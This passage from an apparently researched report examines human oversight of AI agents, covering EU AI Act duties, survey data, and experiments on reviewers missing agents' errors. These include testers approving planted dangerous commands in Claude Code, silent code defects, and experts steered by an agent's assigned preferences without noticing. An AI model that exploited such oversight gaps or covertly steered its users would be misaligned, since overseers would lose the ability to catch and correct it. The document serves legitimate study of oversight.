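Article 14 is more flexible than this criticism suggests. It scales oversight to the system's risks and autonomy, and lets the vendor build in measures beforehand. For example, a vendor could make the agent hold all rejection emails until the HR officer has checked a sample. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that if reacting to an agent is not effective enough, the Act's requirement that oversight be effective could oblige vendors to design for it in advance. The deployer could then have a duty under Article 26 to set the agenda for that oversight. On this reading, whoever writes the recruitment agent's instructions does part of the overseeing, and the law should cover more than the HR officer's competence.

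A more serious gap may lie between the vendor's duties and the deployer's. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that vendors must specify oversight measures but that nothing clearly obliges deployers to implement them. They read the monitoring duty as passive observation, with suspension if a risk appears. Laux read the draft law as making deployers responsible for implementation. The final text partly supports both readings. Deployers must follow the vendor's instructions for use, and Article 26(3) refers to their freedom to organize themselves "for the purpose of implementing" the vendor's measures, which makes little sense if implementation is optional. But the text never states the obligation outright, and regulators cannot settle the matter through enforcement until the duty applies.

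Vendors have a related problem when they build an agent on another company's model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not make the model's developer disclose enough for the vendor to explain the agent's failures to an overseer. Nannini and colleagues go further, concluding that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behavior changes over time in ways nobody can trace. If they are right, the wholesaler could not make such an agent lawful by appointing a better overseer.

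Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had not yet published guidance specifically on agents. Laux says in the podcast that people can't meaningfully monitor agents without using AI tools themselves, because agents work too fast.

### What companies say they do

Company statements tend to describe a type of review without identifying the reviewer. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* (2026), the chief AI officer of Cognizant, an IT services company, says that people must sign off on transactions that its agents initiate, based on criteria such as law and ethics. Cognizant is letting agents decide more by themselves as trust grows. In some cases, another agent examines the work and decides whether a person must review a particular transaction. Whoever configures that second agent therefore partly controls which transactions people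 review.

Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture says in the Oxford podcast that banks are adapting their existing "three lines of defense", in which business units manage their own risks, a separate risk function challenges them, and internal auditors check both. This structure divides the work explicitly, but it does not ensure that the auditors can understand an agent's log or that the risk function hears about a problem before the agent has acted.

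The survey figures available here come from interested parties. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports figures from JumpCloud, which sells software for managing access to company systems. The share of organizations requiring a person to review high-risk AI actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25% in six months, while the share allowing agents to take such actions with no human in the loop rose from 11% to 26%. The most common arrangement, at 44%, was automated review after the event.

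These figures fit Cognizant's account of control loosening as trust grows, but they are weak evidence of how quickly this is happening. Krishna gives no sample size and does not say whether the same organizations answered both times. Chance alone could produce a fall of 15 percentage points with 50 respondents in each round, but almost never with 500. Even in a large sample, the fall could reflect a change in who answered, since firms that adopted agents during those six months may be less cautious than earlier adopters. JumpCloud also has a commercial reason to present the change as alarming, and Krishna's article ends by promoting the company's report.

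JumpCloud uses "high-risk" for actions inside critical databases, live software and communication systems, which differs from the term's meaning in the AI Act. A firm could require approval for every such action and still have no high-risk system under EU law, or it could run a recruitment agent that is high-risk under that law but never accesses a critical database.

TechTarget also reports that Deloitte's 2026 survey on AI in business found that 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, while only 21% of respondents said they had a mature model for governing them. Deloitte sells advice on AI governance, so it benefits if clients believe they are behind. Respondents also judged for themselves whether their models were mature. A bank with three layers of review might call its model immature because it knows the faults, while a small firm might be satisfied with a one-page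 policy.

These percentages don't show who does the reviewing. A firm that requires prior review may give the job to the user who wants the task finished, to a manager who sees a one-line summary, or to a specialist with time to investigate. All three arrangements would count toward JumpCloud's 25%, though they differ greatly in who controls the agent.

### What a record of overrides would add

Firms preparing for the EU AI Act often treat naming a responsible person as proof of oversight. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams point to an organizational chart and assume that it satisfies Article 26(2). The chart shows who has the job, but not whether that person has ever rejected an agent's output or whether a supervisor would let a rejection stand.

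Training certificates also don't show whether the training worked. Laux describes handing an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then ticking a box to confirm that the person has received instruction. Testing the overseer afterward would show whether the instructions worked, but it is slow and expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the same range of options for regulators, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works.

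A record of overrides would fall between the two in cost. One documented case in which the HR officer withdrew a shortlist and the firm accepted a week's delay in hiring is better evidence of authority than any job description. The record would need to show how each case ended, including whether a manager restored the agent's output. It should also include failed attempts, such as when the IT administrator refused a request to pause the agent. Dan Leiva, a consultant interviewed by TechTarget, says that an overseer must be able to push the "red button" without penalty. A firm could check this by looking at what happened to the people who pushed it.

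The number of overrides would not be enough. Two firms could each have a recruitment agent that makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 40 of them wrong, and an overseer who overrides 20.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides that corrected a mistake | 18 | 2 |
| Overrides that introduced a mistake | 2 | 18 |
| Wrong decisions without an overseer | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions with the overseer | 24 | 56 |

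Both firms have an override rate of 2%, but firm B would have done better without its overseer. Some lawmakers worried that an overseer could make results worse. Laux reports that the European Parliament proposed telling overseers not to interfere where doing so would increase risk or harm performance, but the final Article 14 has no such clause.

An auditor who rechecked 100 of the recommendations that each overseer approved would expect to find about two mistakes at firm A and four at firm B, too small a difference to rely on. The auditor would learn far more from reading the 20 overrides at each firm, provided they could tell whether the agent or the overseer was right. That is easier for payments than for hiring, because a firm rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. The auditor would still need the sample of approved cases to estimate how many mistakes the overseer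 missed. If an overseer has never overridden an agent that is wrong 40 times in 1,000, there are no overrides to read, but the sample can still provide evidence of the missed mistakes.

The AI Act does not explicitly require deployers to keep such a record. Article 26(6) requires them to keep the logs that the system generates automatically. Those logs might show an override that the HR officer enters in the software, but not a conversation in which a supervisor talks the officer out of one. Many firms may lack even basic logs. Krishna cites a figure from NHIMG, a group focused on machine-account security, that only 52% of organizations track or audit the data their agents access.

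Keeping the record could also change how often the HR officer overrides the software. Paperwork discourages overrides, but if managers treat a high count as a sign of diligence, the officer may start changing rankings that were fine. It would be safer for the software to log each override automatically and for someone outside the HR department to ask about a few of them later.

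## Experiments on whether reviewers catch an agent's mistakes

A record of overrides contains the mistakes a reviewer caught but not the ones the reviewer missed. Experimenters plant mistakes so that they know which items are wrong and can count how many of them reviewers catch.

### Automation bias before AI agents

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on people using automated systems and decision aids. People monitored the automation poorly when other tasks competed for their attention. Beginners, experts and teams all showed automation bias when a decision aid was imperfect. Simple practice did not fix the poor monitoring, and neither training nor instructions prevented the bias.

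*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

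Those radiologists reviewed one image and one suggestion at a time. Someone who supervises an agent may have to answer dozens of requests, nearly all harmless, while trying to do other work.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on whether users catch dangerous commands. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has traditionally asked users for permission before running a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

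The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check that screens each action before the agent takes it. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six commands that the check had allowed.

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
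| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

A firm that used both the automated check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is hardly better than the check alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the check also blocked but only 5% of those it missed, although catching what the check misses is the usual reason for keeping a person behind it.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This looks like habit, and it fits Aghion and Tirole's model, since someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has little reason to study the next one. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when the command appeared. If it appeared late mainly for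 testers who approved everything quickly, part of the decline would come from differences between the testers.

Developers might do better on their own work. The testers did not own the code, and nobody would lose any data if they approved the wrong command. Their personal loss, L in the earlier calculation of when refusing is worthwhile, was close to zero, so even a tester who recognized the danger had little reason to refuse. The vendor recorded what testers clicked but not what they noticed, so the result can't distinguish inattention from indifference. On the other hand, refusing took only a click, and people tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them.

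Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published these figures in the announcement that made the automated check the default for many customers, and its agents are more useful when they can work for hours without interrupting anyone. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, although a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In real use, about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, a customer, included a block. This suggests that the check lets most work through, but it doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

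The ranking probably holds despite these doubts. Even if developers working on their own code caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 54%.

The new default also changes who oversees the agent. When the check is on, Anthropic's software approves or blocks most actions, and users approve actions themselves mainly when it has blocked the agent repeatedly. A customer's administrators can turn the check off for everyone. If the wholesaler's payments agent worked this way, the vendor, rather than the finance manager, would approve individual actions unless the IT administrator turned the check off.

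Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment gives little reason to expect this to help much if the review consists of answering one more prompt. It did not test the different task of setting aside time to examine one change to a system the reviewer knows well.

### Checking the work without finding the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had more reason to look closely, because their task was to get the agent's code right. The analysis covers 36 participants with at least basic Python programming skills. Each completed six short tasks, in two rounds of three, with a coding agent that wrote one function per task.

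In each round, the agent's code was correct once, failed the supplied tests once because of a defect that a comment pointed out, and once had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the tests but violated a requirement in the written brief. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions included a warning that the supplied tests covered only basic functionality.

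Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable outcome. The rate varied widely by defect. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling function that merged back-to-back classes. A different choice of defects could easily have produced an overall rate of 20% or 60%.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in every case. Sorted by where the checking went wrong, the 43 failures divide as follows.

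| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible fault, but a different one | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect, but did not fix it successfully | 4 |

In 34 of these cases, the participant never produced evidence that would have exposed the fault, though in 28 of them they did more than the study required. For example, testing the billing function with a canceled charge seems sensible, but it would miss the fault because the function handled cancellations correctly. To expose the fault, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund, and know that the total should be zero. Similarly, a bookkeeper who carefully compares the amount on every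 invoice with the amount paid won't catch a fraudster who has changed the bank account number.

Dissanayake and colleagues overstate this finding in their conclusion, where they write that participants never produced the revealing evidence. By their own count, participants produced it in 35 of the 71 cases.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 79% of failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence averaged 4.08 for the scheduling function, which almost nobody fixed.

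Dissanayake and colleagues therefore separate three things that people often treat as one. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioral oversight is the checking that an observer can record, such as opening the code, running a test or asking the agent a question. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the fault. A firm can measure perceived oversight with a questionnaire and behavioral oversight with a software log, but it usually can't measure effective oversight because it doesn't know where the faults are.

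Self-reports had some value. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking as more thorough on the one they fixed, by an average of 0.93 points out of 5. But participants who gave themselves high ratings overall were no more thorough than others. A manager could therefore learn something from a reviewer who reports checking less carefully than usual, but not from comparing two reviewers' ratings.

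Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch, but neither their eye movements nor their heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished success from failure. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of that difference must be time spent repairing the code, so it doesn't show that forcing reviewers to slow down would make them catch more.

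Knowledge of the subject seems to have mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. The groups at either end had only six and seven people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the pattern suggests that skill with AI tools is a poor basis for choosing an overseer.

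Detection also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions turned out. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they targeted the checks better and understood the results more often. One participant concluded that the questions might contain a trap. Practice probably explains part of the improvement, but the result suggests that firms should tell reviewers about the mistakes they missed.

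The effect of seeing an agent fail may be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

People caught more of these hidden defects than of Anthropic's clearly dangerous commands, but the participants and tasks were too different for the two rates to be comparable. The experiments probably show different failures. Many of Anthropic's testers may not have read the command at all, because the prompt interrupted something else. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants mostly did look, but in the wrong place. Sending reviewers fewer prompts could help with inattention, but it would not help reviewers who don't know what to test.

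### Professionals who receive wrong or slanted advice

Most participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were far from expert, whereas physicians have years of training in judging evidence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

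Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct 76.1% of the time, against 90.5%. These averages include the three cases without planted errors, so they understate the errors' effect. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice were right in about 62% of the remaining cases, and the planted errors lowered their accuracy in those cases by roughly 29 percentage points.

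The course did not fully protect these physicians from the AI's errors, which agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training. It may still have helped, but the trial can't show this because it had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether advice with this many errors is worse than no advice.

Many decisions at work have several reasonable answers, unlike a diagnosis, which is right or wrong. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested how far experts let an agent make such decisions for them. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand the program or end it.

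In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), participants made four choices about the analysis, including whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each choice, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The agent argued honestly for that option, and participants did not know that its preference had been assigned.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were also much more likely to switch if the agent leaned the other way. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the four earlier choices also had consequences. In an exploratory analysis, the assigned leans alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing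 the more common one.

Afterward, 15% of participants mentioned the agent in any of their explanations, although 77% repeated its arguments. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration weakens the safeguard against choosing a favorable analysis, but it could hardly produce a difference as large as 86% versus 50%.

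These experts did not miss any mistakes. Accepting a colleague's suggestion between two good options is often a sensible way to save time, and the experiment can't show that resisting would have been better. But it does show that whoever wrote the agent's hidden instructions had real authority over the analysis, because they could have steered most of the choices and the experts would have signed the result in good faith. A record of overrides would be almost empty, and an auditor who read the experts' explanations would seldom learn that an agent had taken part.

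### What laboratory reviewers do not have to deal with

In all of these experiments, the reviewer's decision stood. The testers could block a command with one click, and no manager reinstated it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the researchers gave participants causal power and measured epistemic access and attention. A low-ranking overseer may catch the same mistake but fail to get anyone to act on it, so a laboratory catch rate doesn't measure how often objections succeed.

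Real consequences could raise or lower the share of mistakes that reviewers catch. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully than a paid tester, but may also approve a doubtful command to meet a deadline. The next section covers experiments that vary accountability and incentives.

Mistakes were also unusually common in most of these experiments. The physicians given flawed advice received it in half of their cases, and the agent in *Looks Fine to Me* wrote defective code in four of six tasks. A company would soon stop using a payments agent that made so many mistakes. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session, which is closer to normal work, and they caught the smallest share of mistakes. People who oversee a good agent may therefore miss a larger share of its mistakes than the other experiments suggest.

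Participants also worked without colleagues. At the wholesaler, the bookkeeper could ask the accounts clerk whether a supplier had really changed banks. But colleagues can also make each other less careful, if each assumes the other has checked.

A firm could fill some of these gaps by planting mistakes in its own work. The wholesaler could put one false invoice a week among the bookkeeper's usual ones, with the IT administrator ready to stop the payment. After a year, or about 50 tests, a catch rate of 40% would mean the true rate was probably between 26% and 54%. That range is wide, but the tests would measure a real overseer with a normal workload and a real boss. If the finance manager didn't know which invoices were false, the firm would also find out what happens when the bookkeeper refuses one.

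## Experiments on how a reviewer's position changes what they do

A bookkeeper who has to answer for every missed invoice may check differently from one who shares the job with a colleague, or whose boss mainly wants suppliers paid on time. Experimenters study this by giving people the same mistakes to find under different working conditions. Most of these experiments predate AI agents and used flight simulators, résumés or court cases, so they are better evidence of how people respond to a position than of how well someone would follow an agent through a long task.

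### Professionals who could overrule a biased system

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these studies, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in the summer of 2023. The Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose 12 times between two applicants, either for a job or for a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

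About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both. It favored men strongly and Germans somewhat. Participants knew which model they had, and the researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

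Despite the warning, participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues reported a rate of 55% whether or not the AI was biased. Participants without AI favored women over otherwise similar men. Those with the fair model showed no such preference, and those with the generic model favored men.

Random choices would have matched the model's advice half the time, so these overseers rejected a lot of it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the overseers were no more likely to reject discriminatory advice than fair advice.

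Pay can't explain much of what participants did, though it may have played a part. The generic model was more accurate (about 91% against 85%), and most participants would have earned more by always following whichever model they had, so rejecting a biased recommendation on principle could lose them money. They passed up much of this money anyway.

The study is also known for its finding that company interests override fairness, which comes from 13 participants who volunteered for interviews and small-group workshops after the experiment. The experiment itself took place online and involved no employer. Roval AI's *Adaptive human oversight*, a blog post on supervising agents, wrongly attributes the finding to field experiments in which company interests "consistently overrode individual oversight judgment." The 13 participants saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and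 showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

We can't tell from thirteen volunteers how common this attitude is, or what they would do with a real applicant. The experiment itself gave everyone the same authority to reject any recommendation. It shows that people with this authority don't always use it against discrimination, but it can't show what happens when an overseer has less authority.

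### Making reviewers answerable for mistakes

If overseers put their employer first, the employer could try holding them responsible for accuracy. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people held accountable for their accuracy made fewer automation errors. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins cites this among several studies in which accountability improved people's judgment or performance. Wilkins considers it unclear, however, whether the older findings apply to today's technology.

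A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but not among those the researchers had made accountable.

Professionals responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. A later look at the data found that pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this doesn't show that a firm can create the feeling.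 Pilots also answer for their mistakes every working day, so the experiment may have added little accountability, and the same could be true of an attempt to make an experienced bookkeeper more accountable.

Ordering people to check has even less effect. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulator with an automated aid. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but that their instruments were always right. Six times, the aid failed to announce an event that needed a response, and a student who missed the event made an omission error. Six other times, it gave a wrong instruction, and a student who followed it made a commission error.

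Some students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. Half of them also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. Neither the requirement nor the prompt reduced errors. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they made no fewer omission errors. This kind of training might therefore make the bookkeeper more skeptical of what the agent proposes, but no more likely to look for what it leaves out.

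Accountability for accuracy also requires a known right answer, which the simulator tasks had. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux points out that an overseer of a hiring system has to protect applicants' rights as well as catch inaccurate predictions, and that the deployer and the vendor may interpret fairness differently. Without agreement on the correct outcome, it is hard to prove that the AI misled the overseer, and Laux sees expert testimony as the only workable way to do so for now.

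Without a clear standard of accuracy, managers are likely to hold overseers accountable for something easier to measure. If a bookkeeper's manager asks every Friday about late payments but never about wrong ones, the bookkeeper is accountable for speed. Stricter accountability for speed would probably lead to less checking.

### Sharing a check with a colleague

Another common remedy is to add a reviewer. Roval AI recommends requiring two reviewers for irreversible actions by the riskiest agents, and the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm biometric matches. But in Skitka's experiment, 48 pairs made as many errors as 48 people working alone. One member of each pair flew while the other helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems, much like a second approver who has another job.

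*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), by the psychologist Dietlind Cymek, explains why a second person may add so little. In two experiments, participants monitored an automated process, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. Those who expected the researchers to evaluate only the team's performance cross-checked the automation less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. This drop in effort, which psychologists call social loafing, was large enough that two partners together did no better than one person.

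People also loaf when their partner is a machine. The British Psychological Society reports on a later experiment by Cymek and colleagues, in which 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. According to Talking Logistics' *"Social Loafing" in Human-Robot Teams* (2023), students paired with a robot found an average of 3.3 defects on five occasions late in the task, while students working alone found 4.2. An overseer who knows the agent has already checked an invoice is in much the same position as the students paired with a robot.

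But Cymek's 2018 experiments also support adding reviewers, provided each is accountable for their own checks. Participants who expected feedback on their individual performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person. If two people sign the same form and nobody can tell which of them looked, the firm has recreated the arrangement that failed, in which reviewers share responsibility without individual accountability.

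Loafing alone may not explain why Cymek's pairs did so badly. Suppose a person working alone catches 40% of mistakes, and each partner in a pair catches 30%. If the partners' misses are unrelated, the pair catches 51%. With the same 25% drop per person, and misses still unrelated, a pair does worse than one person only if someone working alone catches more than 89%. Cymek's lone participants may have been that good, partners may have missed the same failures, or the experiments may have been too small to detect a modest gain.

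A firm can reduce shared blind spots by giving its reviewers different information. For example, the wholesaler's clerk could check whether the goods arrived while the bookkeeper checks the bank account.

The firm can also ask the second person to check different payments. The table extends the earlier example, in which the bookkeeper checks 20 of 200 daily payments. It shows how many of the four harmful payments the firm would catch each day if it added a second person who had an hour and equal skill, assuming the two miss harmful payments independently.

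| What the second person does | First 20 chosen at random | First 20 chosen by a good rule |
|---|---|---|
| No second person | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Checks the same 20, with no loafing | 0.3 | 2.25 |
| Checks the same 20, and both catch 25% less | 0.24 | 1.83 |
| Checks 20 others chosen at random | 0.4 | 1.56 |

If invoices are selected at random, the firm should split the work, because a second look at the same invoices mostly repeats the first. Double-checking is worthwhile once a good selection rule has concentrated the harmful payments in one pile, even with some loafing.

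### Working with a more accurate AI

A reviewer's effort also depends on how many errors there seem to be left to find. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from a model in which a recruiter can either follow the AI or put in extra effort that guarantees the right decision. Suppose the effort is worthwhile only if the AI's chance of being right is below 80%. A recruiter whose AI has a 75% chance of being right will check and always be right, so decisions are worse with an AI that has an 85% chance, because the recruiter won't check and will be wrong 15% of the time.

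To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability, which a standardized test had measured. Recruiters received AI recommendations that were right always, about 85% of the time or about 75% of the time, or they received none. They knew how accurate their AI was and had 12 practice cases with feedback. Those with the 75% AI spent longer on each résumé than those with the 85% AI. They also scored higher on a measure that combined correctness with confidence, but not significantly higher on correctness alone.

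Every recruiter could earn the same bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether a larger bonus would keep people alert, although it is sometimes taken as a lesson about incentives. Dell'Acqua suggests that a larger bonus might.

In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), the economist Jason Collins draws a different lesson from the results. He argues that recruiters with the stronger AI were too willing to override it, and that the firm should have left the task to the software. He calculates that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. Those with the stronger AI would have scored 85% if they had never overridden it. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy between the two AI groups would replicate, because it was barely significant and the groups' instructions differed in tone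 as well as in the stated accuracy.

Collins's figures also undermine the model's main assumption, that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right. Real recruiters working alone were less accurate than either imperfect AI. Getting a reviewer to make more effort helps only if the reviewer can improve on the AI's decisions. Recruiters who reported more experience did better than others with the 75%-accurate AI but worse with the 85%-accurate and perfect ones, because they were more inclined to trust their own judgment.

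Payments may still need an overseer despite this result. Dell'Acqua's score counts every wrong decision equally, but one transfer to a fraudster can cost more than a hundred late payments. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could be worth having if they reliably stop the worst mistakes. This experiment did not measure whether reviewers do that.

It is also uncertain whether experience with a poor AI teaches people when to ignore it. Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the 75% AI improved with practice. But *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It also cites British child welfare experts who did correct an algorithm's bad advice.

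### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A firm can also change the point at which the reviewer sees the AI's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge how likely three criminal defendants were to be guilty. For each case, participants read seven witness statements that all supported the same conclusion. A supposed AI system agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

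Half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other half judged it afterward. In the third case, where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's answer.

But the participants who judged first lost most of their advantage when they then had to confirm or change the AI's assessment. At this step, 43.2% of them gave the right answer, against 34.2% of those who saw the AI's assessment first, a difference that could be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 participants and nine cases, had a similar result. People judged more accurately before seeing a wrong answer from the AI, but afterward only 31.3% got all three misleading cases right, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the AI's answer first.

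Few participants simply agreed with the AI. In the third case of the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 ended up with its answer, while 58 chose the right one. The other 67 must have settled on "medium", the only remaining option. A record of overrides would show that five out of six people rejected the AI's mistake, but most of them still got the case wrong. A compromise can still do harm, as when a bookkeeper approves $2,000 of a fraudulent $4,000 invoice.

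The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, and the experiments varied neither their authority nor their rewards. Even so, the results suggest that writing down a judgment first is useful mainly if the firm uses it. Agudo and colleagues propose that people decide first, the AI then gives a second opinion, and another person or a committee settles any disagreement. The authority to settle it would then belong to someone who had not already changed their answer because of the AI.

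Having reviewers work out their own answer before they see the agent's takes time, and for an agent's work it could take too long to be practical. A bookkeeper can look up a supplier's bank account before seeing which one the agent entered, but nobody can write down the right result of a long research or coding task in advance without doing most of the work. The method therefore suits a sample of cases, or single facts that would lead to a serious mistake if the agent got them wrong.

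The form of the AI's help may matter as well as its timing. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* found that people relied increasingly on systems that gave direct answers instead of helping them deliberate, and that this reliance made them worse at noticing obvious errors later.

### What remains untested with agents

The experiments with agents and chatbots in the previous section varied the mistakes or the advice but gave all reviewers the same position. The older experiments varied some working conditions but not others that could matter more inside a firm. None of them put a junior reviewer under a manager who wanted the work approved, or compared people who faced consequences for delay with people who did not.

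| Working condition | Closest existing evidence | A possible test with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Thirteen professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they put their employer first | Tell some reviewers that a senior manager has already approved the agent's plan |
| Penalty for delay | None of these experiments varied it | Reduce some reviewers' pay for each minute that a legitimate action waits |
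| Whether a refusal stands | Participants' own decisions were final | Have a manager reinstate some refused actions, then see whether reviewers refuse less |
| Workload | Cymek and Skitka gave participants other tasks, but did not vary the load | Give some reviewers one agent to watch and others five |

Such tests would not need unusual resources. If 14% of reviewers normally catch a dangerous action, as in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, groups of about 140 reviewers would usually be enough to detect a working condition that doubled that rate. A study with as many testers as Anthropic's could compare seven conditions.

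The test of reinstated refusals would be especially informative because it would distinguish reviewers who can't recognize a bad action from those who have learned that objecting is pointless. More training might help the first group, but the second needs a manager who lets refusals stand. Adding another reviewer or a stricter penalty for mistakes would not meet that need.

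## Usage records: what people approve, interrupt and switch off

Logs of everyday agent use cover people doing their own work, with real consequences and their usual managers and deadlines. Nobody plants mistakes in that work to test users, so a log can show that a user approved an action but seldom whether they should have. Most of the published figures are about Claude Code, and most come from its developer, Anthropic.

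### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

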